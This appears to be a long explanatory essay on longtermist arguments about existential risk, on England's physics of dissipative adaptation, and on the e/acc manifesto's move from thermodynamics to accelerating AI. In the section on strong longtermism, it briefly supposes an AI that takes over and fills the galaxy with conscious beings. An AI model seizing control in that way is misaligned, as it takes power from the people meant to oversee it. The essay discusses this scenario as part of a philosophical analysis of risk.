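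The balance changes again if medicine might soon halt ageing. Some people alive now could then enjoy the settled universe for an immensely long time, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. They would miss that future if humanity went extinct, but also if they died before it arrived. On a person-affecting view we therefore have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while we wait, whereas on the total view Bostrom's rule is that safety always comes first.

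### The case for strong longtermism

Bostrom wrote mainly for utilitarians, but his successors wanted to persuade other people too. According to Greaves and MacAskill, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued from somewhat broader assumptions in 2013 that doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory matters most. A trajectory includes both how well things go and how long they last.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He argues for reducing that risk by appealing to the scale of the possible future, but also to our debt to earlier generations and an ideal of character. He pictures humanity as a single agent, still very young, that could grow in patience, prudence and compassion. MacAskill relies more on welfare. In a popular 2022 book, he defends the view that creating happy people is good. He also wants to improve the values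 that will guide whoever exists, a theme he develops further in the essay series *Better Futures*.

Greaves and MacAskill, who give the most careful version of the argument, define strong longtermism as the view that, in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future and do most of their good then. They count everything from about a century on as the far future. They test the view by comparing ways of spending money. Charities that distribute mosquito nets to prevent malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

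To estimate the good that $100 could do in the far future, we need to know how many people there will be. Greaves and MacAskill think the expected number is at least 10²⁴. A small chance of a vast future dominates any such estimate. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance that 10³⁶ people will live across the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number. Because readers may find this too speculative, they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ people and with 10¹⁴, the total if ten billion people a century live on Earth for a million years and nobody ever leaves. The table gives the value of spending $100, measured in equivalent lives saved.

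| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With 10²⁴ or 10¹⁸ future people, all three do better than nets. With 10¹⁴, asteroid detection does far worse, pandemic preparation does slightly worse, and only AI safety still does better. But the figures for AI have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. They say that no hard data exist on how much such spending achieves. Still, even on the smallest population estimate, nets would do better than AI safety only if these figures were several thousand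 times too optimistic.

The table treats value as total welfare, and Greaves and MacAskill then ask what happens if we drop that assumption. Asteroids and pandemics threaten to prevent future people from existing, so anyone who sees no loss in that has less reason to spend money on reducing those risks. Greaves and MacAskill think AI is different because an AI that took over, or a dictator who used one to stay in power forever, might fill the galaxy with conscious beings. We can care how well those beings' lives go without thinking it good that there are so many of them. This makes their case less dependent on the total view, as long as the beings are conscious. If unconscious machines replace us, there is no later population whose lives could go better or worse, so on a person-affecting view the takeover is much like any other extinction.

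Greaves and MacAskill also address people who reject the idea that we must always do the most good. By ordinary moral standards, people have to sacrifice more when more is at stake. In wartime, for example, they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. Greaves and MacAskill think the stakes for the far future are large enough to require sacrifices from people in rich countries, though they deny that this would justify atrocities.

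### More lives or better lives

Parfit himself found the best-known objection to adding up welfare. Twenty trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 0.1, have twice the total welfare of ten billion people with wonderful lives, each with a welfare of 100. The total view therefore ranks the larger population as better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, traces it to valuing a state of affairs by simply adding up whatever makes life worth living. A civilisation with a galaxy's energy could face this choice in practice, because it could run more minds if each needed less energy.

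Replacing the total with the average avoids this conclusion but leads to others that are hard to accept. It implies that if Adam and Eve had lived superbly and had no children, that would have been better than a history in which millions of people lived almost as well. Parfit also considers capping the value of happiness, so that beyond some number, more happy people add nothing. But few of us would cap the badness of suffering. Once happiness had reached its limit, every further person who suffered would make things worse with nothing to offset it, so a large enough population could be worse than none even if nearly everyone in it flourished.

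Parfit admitted that he never found a theory that satisfied him, but he comfortably believed both that extinction would be terrible and that the repugnant conclusion is false. We can prefer a flourishing future to an empty one without agreeing to swap it for a larger one in which people are worse off. The objection weakens the case for expansion more than the case for preventing extinction. Parfit discusses a cap on the value of numbers *within any period*, and says that most people who accepted a cap would think ten billion people had already reached it. On that view, it would still be very good for civilisation to last another billion years, but filling the galaxy with people during that time would add no value.

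### People who may never exist

Some philosophers object to counting merely possible people at all. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes the view that, other things being equal, human extinction makes things neither better nor worse. On this view, what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist.

Parfit's reply begins with a choice about natural resources. If we use them up, life in two centuries will be worse than if we had saved them. But using them up will also change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be alive. Provided their lives are worth living, none of these people can complain, because they would never have been born if we had saved the resources. Using everything up still seems wrong, but anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone has trouble explaining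 why. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about climate change, which will mostly harm people whose existence depends on what we do about it.

The example shows that we should care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not that we ought to create more of them. One can accept it and remain neutral about how many people there are. To go further, Parfit considers the idea that we can benefit people by causing them to exist. But if we then try to give people the greatest total benefit, we return to the repugnant conclusion. Thornley objects that person-affecting views make our obligations depend on whether someone in one outcome is the same person as someone in another, which may be a question for metaphysics in strange cases, such as when one person splits into two. Such cases count against person-affecting views, but the ordinary thought that nobody misses out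 by never being born is still a serious objection to valuing expansion for its own sake.

### Small chances of vast gains

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, so if you go by expected value, you should take it. Yet if you do, the thousand people will almost certainly die and no one else will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, count reliance on such gambles among the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

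They reply first that refusing to gamble on minute chances of enormous benefits has its own drawback, as Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas showed. If you are sure to get a benefit, trading it for a slightly lower chance of a far larger one looks like a good deal. So does each similar trade after that, but after enough of them you have only a minute chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid ending up there, you must at some point refuse a trade that barely lowers your chance, no matter how much larger the benefit it offers.

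Their other reply is that the chances are not that small. They think $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. People take precautions against much smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. But a person who gives $10,000 would have only about a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and few of us ordinarily act on odds like that.

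The expected number of future people can also depend on remote chances. The estimate of 10¹⁸ requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that we will settle the solar system. Greaves and MacAskill think the chance is much higher, and ask whether learning that our descendants had spread to many solar systems would surprise you as much as winning the lottery. It probably wouldn't surprise most people that much. The vast numbers are therefore hard to ignore, though they don't show whether those people would be happy.

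### A future that stays dangerous

Bostrom assumes in his calculation that once people have settled the stars, they will last for a billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this is hard to reconcile with the belief that we are now in great danger. He begins with a model he credits to Ord, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the world is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent, but only four if it is 20 per cent.

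In this model, halving this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A larger risk leaves more room for improvement but also makes a long future less likely, and the two effects cancel. At 20 per cent, people who survive this century can expect five more centuries' worth of value, so an extra percentage point of survival is worth about five years. Bostrom's figure was ten million years. Much lower risks also add up over time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001 per cent risk every thousand years, which leaves less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving a billion years.

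Thorstad allows that expansion could make later centuries more valuable. If value grows with the square of time, the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 present centuries if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20 per cent.

Longtermists such as Ord reply that the danger will pass. They think we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, with enough power to destroy ourselves but too little wisdom to handle it. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the case for reducing risk, but only if the danger ends soon and then nearly disappears. If the risk is 20 per cent in each of two dangerous centuries and 0.01 per cent in each century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same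 cut is worth three centuries. He compares this to facing a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Someone who faces those odds for a weekend should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but someone who faces them for a year might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom will reduce the risk enough. Uniting the world's countries, for instance, would give a government more people to protect, but even a country with only 5 per cent of humanity would gain at most twentyfold, and China and India each have more than 15 per cent. He also examines Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that people will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. If so, faster growth might get us out of danger sooner, which accelerationists would welcome. Thorstad objects that the gravest risks come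 from new technology rather than from consumption, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting a singleton in control of civilisation.

Reducing existential risk can have enormous expected value even if longtermists are not sure that the danger will pass. Suppose there is just a 1 per cent chance that, after two dangerous centuries, the risk falls to one in ten million per century, low enough for civilisation to last a billion years on average. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1,600 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. So Thorstad has shown how much of the expected value depends on a forecast that civilisation will one day be thousands of times safer than many longtermists think it is now, but he has not ruled out that this value is enormous.

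*Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), includes chapters by supporters and critics on whether we can predict the far future, what we owe to the people in it and where animals fit in. In their chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They do not decide whether a more expansive form, which would call for far greater investment in longtermist priorities, is more plausible. Greaves and MacAskill had left a similar question open in 2021. They thought the world was spending far too little on the long-term future, but were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's output already went to the most valuable work of this kind.

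## What the physics of dissipative adaptation shows

Longtermists base their estimates on forecasts of how many people will live and how long civilisation will last. Verdon makes a forecast about matter in general, which he bases on England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. England started from an exact law about how likely a process is to run backwards. That law has held up in experiments, but the hypothesis is much less certain. Even if it is true, it doesn't imply that whatever dissipates most will win.

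### The odds of running backwards

Puddles in warm kitchens don't freeze, and in 1999 the chemist Gavin Crooks worked out exactly how unlikely such reversals are. In *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, he gives the example of a gas in a cylinder whose walls let heat through, so that the surroundings hold it at a constant temperature. Someone pushes the piston in at a steady speed and compresses the gas. In the reverse process, the gas starts at the smaller volume and the piston moves out at the same speed. Because molecules move at random, each repetition produces a slightly different amount of entropy. Crooks proved that

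*P*_F(*ω*) / *P*_R(−*ω*) = e^*ω*

Here *ω* is the entropy the process produces in the gas and its surroundings together, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant *k* (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). *P*_F(*ω*) is the probability that the forward process, compression, produces that much entropy. *P*_R(−*ω*) is the probability that the reverse process, expansion, lowers total entropy by the same amount. e is about 2.718.

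If the gas starts and ends in equilibrium, *ω* is the work done on it minus the rise in its free energy, divided by *kT*. *kT* (Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature) is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. Suppose compressing a tiny sample of gas raises its free energy by 3 *kT*, and in one trial the piston does 5 *kT* of work. Then *ω* is 2, and e² is about 7.4. So compression is about 7.4 times as likely to take 5 *kT* of work as expansion is to return 5 *kT*. If the work is 3 *kT*, *ω* is zero, and compression is as likely to take that much work as expansion is to return it.

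Researchers can use the Crooks relation to measure an unknown free energy difference. They repeatedly pull a folded strand of RNA apart and let it refold, then look for the amount of work that is equally likely in both directions. *The Crooks relation and its connection to the detailed balance principle* (2010) cites experiments that confirmed the relation and used it to find the free energy difference between folded and unfolded RNA.

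Reversals quickly become unobservable as *ω* grows. At *ω* = 10 the ratio is already about 22,000. The kilogram of melting ice raised total entropy by 83 joules per kelvin, which is about 6 × 10²⁴ units, so the odds against the reverse are about e to the power of 6 × 10²⁴. The relation also implies that entropy production can't be negative on average, which is the second law.

Crooks assumed a classical system, surroundings at one constant temperature, and suitable starting and finishing conditions, such as equilibrium. His result holds even when the process is fast or violent, and very few laws of physics hold for systems driven so hard. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) places his result in a family of relations that physicists have proved for several kinds of motion. Bochkov and Kuzovlev had found relations of this kind earlier, but few people noticed, partly because the relations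 were so hard to test.

The Crooks fluctuation theorem compares a process with its reverse, but predicting what matter will turn into requires comparing different outcomes with each other. England's work on that second comparison is more speculative.

### The heat a replicator must release

England first asked how much heat a living thing must give off to copy itself. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), he derives a minimum. England (2012) sets out the reasoning in an earlier draft, which goes roughly as follows:

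1. Sort the possible arrangements of atoms in a flask into two groups. In group I the flask contains one bacterium and plenty of food. In group II it contains two bacteria, less food and more waste. (England imagines asking a microbiologist to count the live cells in each arrangement.)
2. Apply the relation between forward and reverse paths to every path from I to II, and average. The average of e^(−total entropy produced) equals the probability of going from II back to I, divided by the probability of going from I to II.
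3. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. So the average entropy produced must be at least the logarithm of the ratio between the forward and reverse probabilities.

In symbols, with entropy again in units of *k*,

⟨*Q*⟩/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln[*P*(I→II) / *P*(II→I)]

where ⟨*Q*⟩ is the average heat given off and Δ*S* is the change in the entropy of the flask's contents. If a replicator makes copies at a rate *g* and its copies fall back into their ingredients at a rate *δ*, England takes the right-hand side to be ln(*g*/*δ*). A replicator that copies itself a thousand times faster than it falls apart must therefore produce at least 6.9 units of entropy per copy. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's underlying relation without assuming that molecules move at random.

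No one has observed an *E. coli* bacterium turning back into broth, so England estimated the probability from how long its proteins last. A cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which link amino acids into proteins. A bond typically lasts about 600 years in water, while the cell divides in 20 minutes, so any given bond has about a 1 in 16 million chance of breaking during one division. The natural logarithm of 16 million is 16.6, so the odds against all the bonds breaking in that time amount to 16.6 units of entropy per bond.

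England doubles this figure because the other bacterium must not multiply in the meantime. It is so ready to grow that a pause is extraordinarily unlikely, and the most likely way back to one cell is for it to divide and for one of its daughters to disintegrate too. Doubling gives 33 units per bond. He adds at most 10 more for the order created when loose amino acids are joined into proteins, so the cell must give off at least about 43 *kT* of heat per bond. The measured heat is about 220 *kT* per bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule for the whole division.

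The bacterium therefore releases about five times the minimum. MIT News reported the published result as at most about six times the minimum. In the 2012 draft, England used a different formula for the chance of disintegration and concluded that the bacterium released less than three times the minimum. The true minimum is probably higher than his estimate, since he ignored how unlikely it is that carbon dioxide would turn back into oxygen.

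England also compared replicators made of RNA and DNA. For an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years, he put the minimum at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that joins its parts supplies about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16 kilocalories, more than the same reaction supplies. He found this intriguing because other scientists had argued on different grounds that life began with RNA.

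Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, objects to this use of the bound. If each replicator has a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of falling back into its exact ingredients, the minimum entropy per copy in a population of *n* replicators is ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n*. A population of a million would need 13.8 more units per copy than a single replicator, and larger populations would need more. But a replicator's chemistry fixes a finite amount of entropy per copy, so a large enough population would violate the bound.

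Kolchinsky concludes that no such replicator can exist. When a molecule helps to make another like itself, the exact reverse reaction requires two of them to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population. Replicators can also break down into waste, but that is a separate reaction, and no universal law ties its speed to the heat released in copying. This undermines the comparison of RNA with DNA, because the half-lives describe how long water takes to cut a strand, which is not the reverse of the reaction that built it. Kolchinsky does not dispute the general inequality between a process and its exact reverse.

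Even for a process it covers, the inequality sets only a minimum. A bacterium that wastefully burned extra sugar would produce more heat without growing any faster. The bound also doesn't determine whether replicators will appear, or whether those that release more heat will displace those that release less.

### What makes one outcome likelier than another

England and two colleagues took up this comparison in the paper that e/acc's founders cite. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while an outside force, such as an oscillating field, does work on it. After some time the particles may end up in state A or state B. By applying the relation between forward and reverse probabilities to both outcomes, they get a formula that we can write as

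ln(*P*_A / *P*_B) = Δ*C* + Δ*R* + Δ*Ψ* − Δ*Φ*

*P*_A and *P*_B are the probabilities of reaching A and B, and each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. The terms are:

- *C*, closeness to equilibrium. It is zero if the particles are spread over the end state's microscopic arrangements as they would be at equilibrium, and negative otherwise.
- *R*, ease of reversal. It is the logarithm of the probability of getting back from the end state to the starting point in the same amount of time.
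- *Ψ*, the average dissipated work on the way to the end state, in units of *kT*. This is the work done by the outside force minus whatever the system stores as free energy.
- *Φ*, a correction for the spread of dissipation. It is zero if every path to the end state dissipates the same amount, and it grows as the paths differ, because paths that dissipate very little count heavily.

A state is more likely if it is easier to leave, because a state that is easy to leave is usually also easy to reach. In the same way, lowering a hill between two valleys makes it easier to cross in both directions.

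The next table uses invented numbers to compare three pairs of outcomes. In each pair, A dissipates more than B on average.

| What differs between A and B | Δ*C* | Δ*R* | Δ*Ψ* | Δ*Φ* | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only average dissipation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 148 to 1 for A |
| A is also much harder to reverse | 0 | −25 | 20 | 0 | 148 to 1 for B |
| A's dissipation is also less reliable | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.7 to 1 for B |

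In the last row, every path to B dissipates 3 *kT*, while half the paths to A dissipate 1 *kT* and the other half 9 *kT*. Paths to A dissipate more on average, at 5 *kT*, but B is still more likely.

The middle row is a serious problem for any simple rule. Energy lost as heat can't help a system retrace its path, so outcomes that dissipate a lot also tend to be hard to reverse. A may therefore lose in one term what it gains in another. We would need the reversal probabilities to find out which effect is larger, and Perunov and colleagues admit that this requires knowing the rates of every possible transition. At that point, they write, "we may as well run a fully detailed microscopic simulation".

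They illustrate the favourable case with a particle that sits in the middle of three valleys in a row. Let the hills between the valleys be 10 *kT* high. An outside force rapidly moves the left-hand valley and hill up and down together by as much as 5 *kT*. When they are at their lowest, the particle has to climb only 5 *kT* to go left, so it is 148 times as likely to jump left as right. Averaged over a cycle, the ratio is about 27. A particle that jumps left when the hill is lowest lands 5 *kT* below where it started and gives off the difference as heat.

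So in this example the particle usually goes where it dissipates more. But Perunov and colleagues chose the movements of the hill and the valley so that the climb back from the left is always 10 *kT*, the same as from the right. This makes the reversal terms equal, as in the first row of the table. They say the idea that driven systems go wherever they will dissipate more heat is "too simple to be true in general".

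They give another example with two kinds of replicator, one of which copies itself twice as fast. If we compare only outcomes that are equally easy to reverse, the most likely are those in which the faster kind has taken over, and these are also the outcomes that produced the most entropy. As they say themselves, we could have predicted the winner from the growth rates alone. The result also depends on an assumption that both kinds have the same rate of reversal. If the faster kind were reversed twice as fast as well, as would happen if it had a better catalyst, each copy would produce no more entropy than a copy of the slower kind, and it would still win. (In this model reversal takes two replicators, so it avoids the inconsistency that Kolchinsky later found in England's earlier bound.)

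In the formula, dissipation can make an outcome more likely only if it occurs on the way to that outcome, so a system isn't favoured simply for using a lot of energy continually. Once a driven system has settled into a steady state, *Ψ* and *Φ* are equal and cancel, however much heat it gives off. Perunov and colleagues attribute this to futile cycles, in which the system absorbs energy, dissipates it and returns to where it started.

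England argues that dissipation should matter in general. A large collection of particles has a vast number of possible arrangements. Many of them should be about equally close to equilibrium and equally easy to reach and reverse, but should differ greatly in how much energy the system absorbs along the way. Among these, the likely outcomes will be the ones with a history of reliably high dissipation. A structure that happens to absorb energy well can use it to get over a barrier and change shape, and once the energy has left as heat, the change is hard to undo. As such changes accumulate, the structure comes to look designed to absorb energy from that particular source. This could happen without heredity or natural selection.

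England treated this as a speculative hypothesis that experimenters would have to test in particular systems. He also warned that a structure that has absorbed energy in the past will not necessarily keep absorbing it. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's voice may absorb energy well until it breaks, and the most likely result is shards. So dissipation need not increase over time, even if the hypothesis is correct.

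Readers could easily miss these qualifications. In a summary for a wider audience, Perunov and colleagues wrote that the probability of ending up in a state is proportional to the flow of energy on the way there, a much stronger claim than their formula supports. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) were more careful in an earlier version of the paper, where they stated that their theory does not predict that a system will follow the paths with the highest average dissipation, because the spread in dissipation may be just as large.

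### From resonance to low rattling

England found several experiments from before 2016 encouraging. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon put 40 conducting beads in oil under a strong voltage. The beads gathered into branching structures that let more current through, and the rate of dissipation tended to rise as these formed. Ito and colleagues let silver nanoparticles assemble in laser light with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres. The particles formed clumps, and the wavelength they absorbed best shifted towards the laser's. Carnall and colleagues shook a solution of molecules that stack into fibres. Shaking broke the fibres, creating new ends where they could grow. This helped a type that grew more slowly but broke more easily to compete with its rival.

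In each case the outside force affected which structures formed, and those structures suited the force in some way. But none of these researchers measured the four terms of the formula, so the results are consistent with dissipative adaptation but don't strictly test it. The results also have more ordinary explanations. For example, fibres grow from their ends, so breaking them helps by creating more ends.

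Kachman, Owen and England (2017) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, which simulates a toy chemical mixture of particles that move at random and react with one another while a periodic force pushes them. Structures that naturally vibrate at the frequency of the force absorb more energy from it, much as a child's swing goes higher if you push in time with it. The mixture came to resonate at the frequency of the force. The extra energy that the resonant structures absorbed was key to stabilising them, as the hypothesis predicts.

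In the same year, Horowitz and England simulated networks of 25 chemicals with randomly chosen reactions, in *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*. The environment could push some of the reactions hard, but only if the chemicals were present in rare combinations of concentrations. Some networks settled near equilibrium, but the networks ended up in states where the push was extremely strong more often than chance would explain. This shows that matter can come to draw on a source of energy that is hard to reach, without natural selection. However, both simulations came from England's own group, and a toy chemistry with a force chosen by the experimenter is very different from a real pond.

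In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly leading to self-dividing fibrils*, te Brinke and colleagues (2018) worked with FtsZ, a real protein that helps bacteria divide. They enclosed it in droplets without membranes. FtsZ assembles into filaments when it has GTP, a molecule that supplies chemical energy, and the droplets limited how much GTP reached it. The filaments grew at their tips, stretched the droplets into long fibrils, and then divided them in two. This behavior is lifelike, but it hardly confirms England's formula. Te Brinke and colleagues explain the growth and division by reactions, diffusion and the way the liquid clings to the filaments. They also started with a protein that evolution had already shaped for division.

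England and his collaborators have since developed a different prediction. Chvykov and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, call the random motion that an outside force causes in a given configuration its "rattling". A configuration that the force shakes violently soon turns into another one, whereas a configuration that it barely disturbs can last. A driven system should therefore spend most of its time where rattling is low. Their approximate rule is

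*P* ∝ e^(−*γR*)

where *P* is the probability of finding the system in a configuration, *R* is a logarithmic measure of how strongly it rattles there, and *γ* is a constant that depends on the system. Sand on a vibrating metal plate behaves in a similar way. The grains bounce about wherever the plate is moving and collect along the lines where it is still.

Chvykov and colleagues tested the rule with three small robots inside a ring. Each robot could flap its two arms but could travel only by pushing against the others or the ring. When the arms followed a regular pattern, the robots repeatedly fell into a few orderly "dances" with low rattling. When the experimenters made the arm movements random, the order disappeared. By changing the pattern, they could also choose which dances appeared.

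This is better evidence than a structure that merely looks well adapted, because researchers can estimate rattling for each configuration and then check where the robots spend their time. But it no longer supports a general preference for dissipation. A system may reduce its rattling by finding an orderly way to absorb a lot of energy, or by moving to where the force can hardly reach it, as the sand on the plate does. Like the earlier formula, the rule has limits, because it assumes that the system's motion is complicated enough to treat as largely random, which is plainly false of a simple machine such as a clock.

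### Maximum entropy production

People often confuse England's hypothesis with the older maximum entropy production principle, according to which a system far from equilibrium settles into whichever steady state produces entropy fastest, subject to the constraints on it. Perunov and colleagues' formula instead concerns how much the system dissipated on the way to the state it ends up in.

A simple electrical circuit shows that the principle needs qualification. Suppose a steady current of 6 amperes passes through two resistors in parallel, one of 1 ohm and the other of 2 ohms, both at room temperature. The current divides so that 4 amperes go through the first and 2 through the second, which produces 24 watts of heat. If it divided equally, it would produce 27 watts, and if it all went through the first resistor, 36 watts. Of all the possible divisions, the actual one produces the *least*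 heat and therefore the least entropy.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine proved that a system near equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, typically settles into the steady state with the lowest rate of entropy production that the constraints allow. He and others hoped to explain the organisation of living things in this way, but most living things are too far from equilibrium for his result to apply. England accepts the result near equilibrium, where dissipative adaptation means only that a system produces extra entropy while it is settling down, before its rate of production falls to the minimum.

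Supporters of maximum entropy production point to cases where it works surprisingly well. In 1975 the atmospheric physicist Garth Paltridge used an equivalent assumption in a simple climate model and reproduced the broad pattern of temperature and cloud from the equator to the poles. The beads in oil also moved towards faster dissipation. Supporters can also say that the principle is meant for systems with many ways of carrying the same flow, such as a turbulent atmosphere, rather than for a pair of resistors.

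It is hard to say in advance which systems these are and, as with Lotka's law of energy flow, which constraints to include. Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle from information theory in the 2000s, but Grinstein and Linsker (2007) found an error that invalidates his derivation far from equilibrium, which is where people most want to use it. Without an agreed derivation, the principle is a useful guess in some problems rather than a law of nature.

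### A drive from outside

Perunov and colleagues' theory requires an outside force that can do work on the system, and surroundings that can absorb its heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses which systems meet these conditions. A dish of bacteria meets them if somebody keeps it warm and regularly shakes it. So does the Earth, which receives sunlight and sheds heat into cold space. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it to supply energy.

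The essay then uses the example of a single tree growing in dark soil to test how much the theory predicts even where it applies. The leaves turn some of the sunlight into sugar, which the tree later uses, and eventually all that energy becomes heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would warm the soil and become heat at once. The total is about the same, so average dissipation gives little reason to expect a tree rather than bare ground. A tree on pale sand would increase dissipation more, because leaves reflect less light than sand does, but this depends on the colour of the ground rather than on how complex or alive the tree is.

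The same point applies to whole planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total amount of sunlight, which it turns into heat without any help from living things. To explain why life arose on the Earth and not on Mercury, we have to know about water, temperature and chemistry. In the formula, these details affect the terms for closeness to equilibrium and ease of reversal, which nobody can calculate for a planet. A biologist who knew enough to calculate them would already know most of what they needed to work out whether life could exist there.

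Industry has not changed the Earth's total by much either. People use about 20 trillion watts, roughly one six-thousandth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Burning coal and oil releases solar energy that plants stored millions of years ago. Nuclear power is a clearer case of extra dissipation, since most of the uranium used in reactors would otherwise have kept its energy for a very long time. But reactors have existed only since the 1940s, so they can't help explain how complex life arose.

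A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with collectors would dissipate far more than a lifeless solar system does, but the theory does not show that such a civilisation is likely. Most of the Sun's light misses every planet and travels on through nearly empty space, and the collectors would turn that light into heat much sooner. In the formula, this extra dissipation favours the civilisation. But the civilisation would also be an extremely complicated outcome, which our solar system could reach only through a long series of unlikely steps. The reversal term might outweigh any advantage from dissipation, and nobody can calculate either.

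Dissipative adaptation can still happen around individual stars, even though the universe as a whole has no outside drive. A star can drive the matter on its planets for billions of years, and structures suited to its light might develop on each planet. But the star uses up its own free energy in doing so, and nothing outside the universe will replace that energy.

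## The 2022 argument from thermodynamics to acceleration

Verdon and bayeslord begin their manifesto with England's hypothesis and, about twenty short points later, arrive at free markets for AI. They describe *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as "quickly put together" notes, so a fair reader has to supply some of the connections. Leaving aside their remarks on consciousness, the argument runs roughly as follows:

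1. Life began when matter rearranged itself to extract energy from its surroundings, which helped it to preserve and copy its own form.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
3. This explains why living things replicate, since more of them use up free energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
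4. Intelligence is a quicker form of this adaptation. It lets living things spot patterns that help them get resources.
5. Companies and states are larger organisms made up of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources typically go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole.
6. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, which finds energy and "utility" and uses them to maintain and enlarge civilisation.
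7. We should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process go faster.
8. Varied, competing firms and ideas adapt better than anything under central control. Governments should therefore let the market work out how to use new technology, including AI.

Steps 1 to 6 describe how things are or tend to be. Step 7 is the first recommendation, and none of the earlier steps establishes that growth is good.

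### From matter to markets

Verdon and bayeslord state as fact what England offered as a speculative hypothesis. They also say it follows from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates the work of Jarzynski and Crooks with an older result about systems near equilibrium. The inference is a more serious problem than the name. England's formula has other terms besides dissipation, so it does not imply that the most dissipative future is exponentially more likely. It also does not apply to the universe as a whole.

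Limiting the argument to the Earth, which the Sun does drive, and starting again from biology would not establish a role for entropy, because biologists can explain replication without it. If two strains of yeast eat sugar at the same speed, but one makes twice as many new cells from each gram, that strain will take over, although it gives off less heat per cell. Lotka's argument about untapped energy is a better basis for step 3, because a species that can use a neglected source of food will usually multiply. Lotka's argument does not depend on England's physics, though he himself stated it with reservations.

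Intelligence helps some animals find food, but it also takes a lot of energy, and most of the Earth's living matter is plants and microbes, which have no brains. Biology supports the claim that intelligence is an advantage in some circumstances, which is much weaker than the claim that there is a general tendency towards more of it.

The argument is harder to defend when it is applied to companies. Companies compete for customers and profits, and energy is one of their costs. A bakery that halves its gas bill and sells the same bread makes more money and dissipates less energy. The best reply is the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Greater efficiency makes energy cheaper to use, so people find more uses for it. This has often happened, but it is an economic regularity with exceptions.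 Britain's energy use has fallen since about 2005 while its economy has grown, though partly because it imports more of what it once made.

Markets also don't reliably send resources to whoever is most useful to civilisation. A factory that poisons a river can prosper if the people downstream have no way to charge it for the damage. Verdon's answer for AI, given on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is that whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does, so that customers will want reliable products. This is sensible, but it relies on courts and a state to enforce their judgments, and it works only if somebody survives to sue and the company can pay for the harm.

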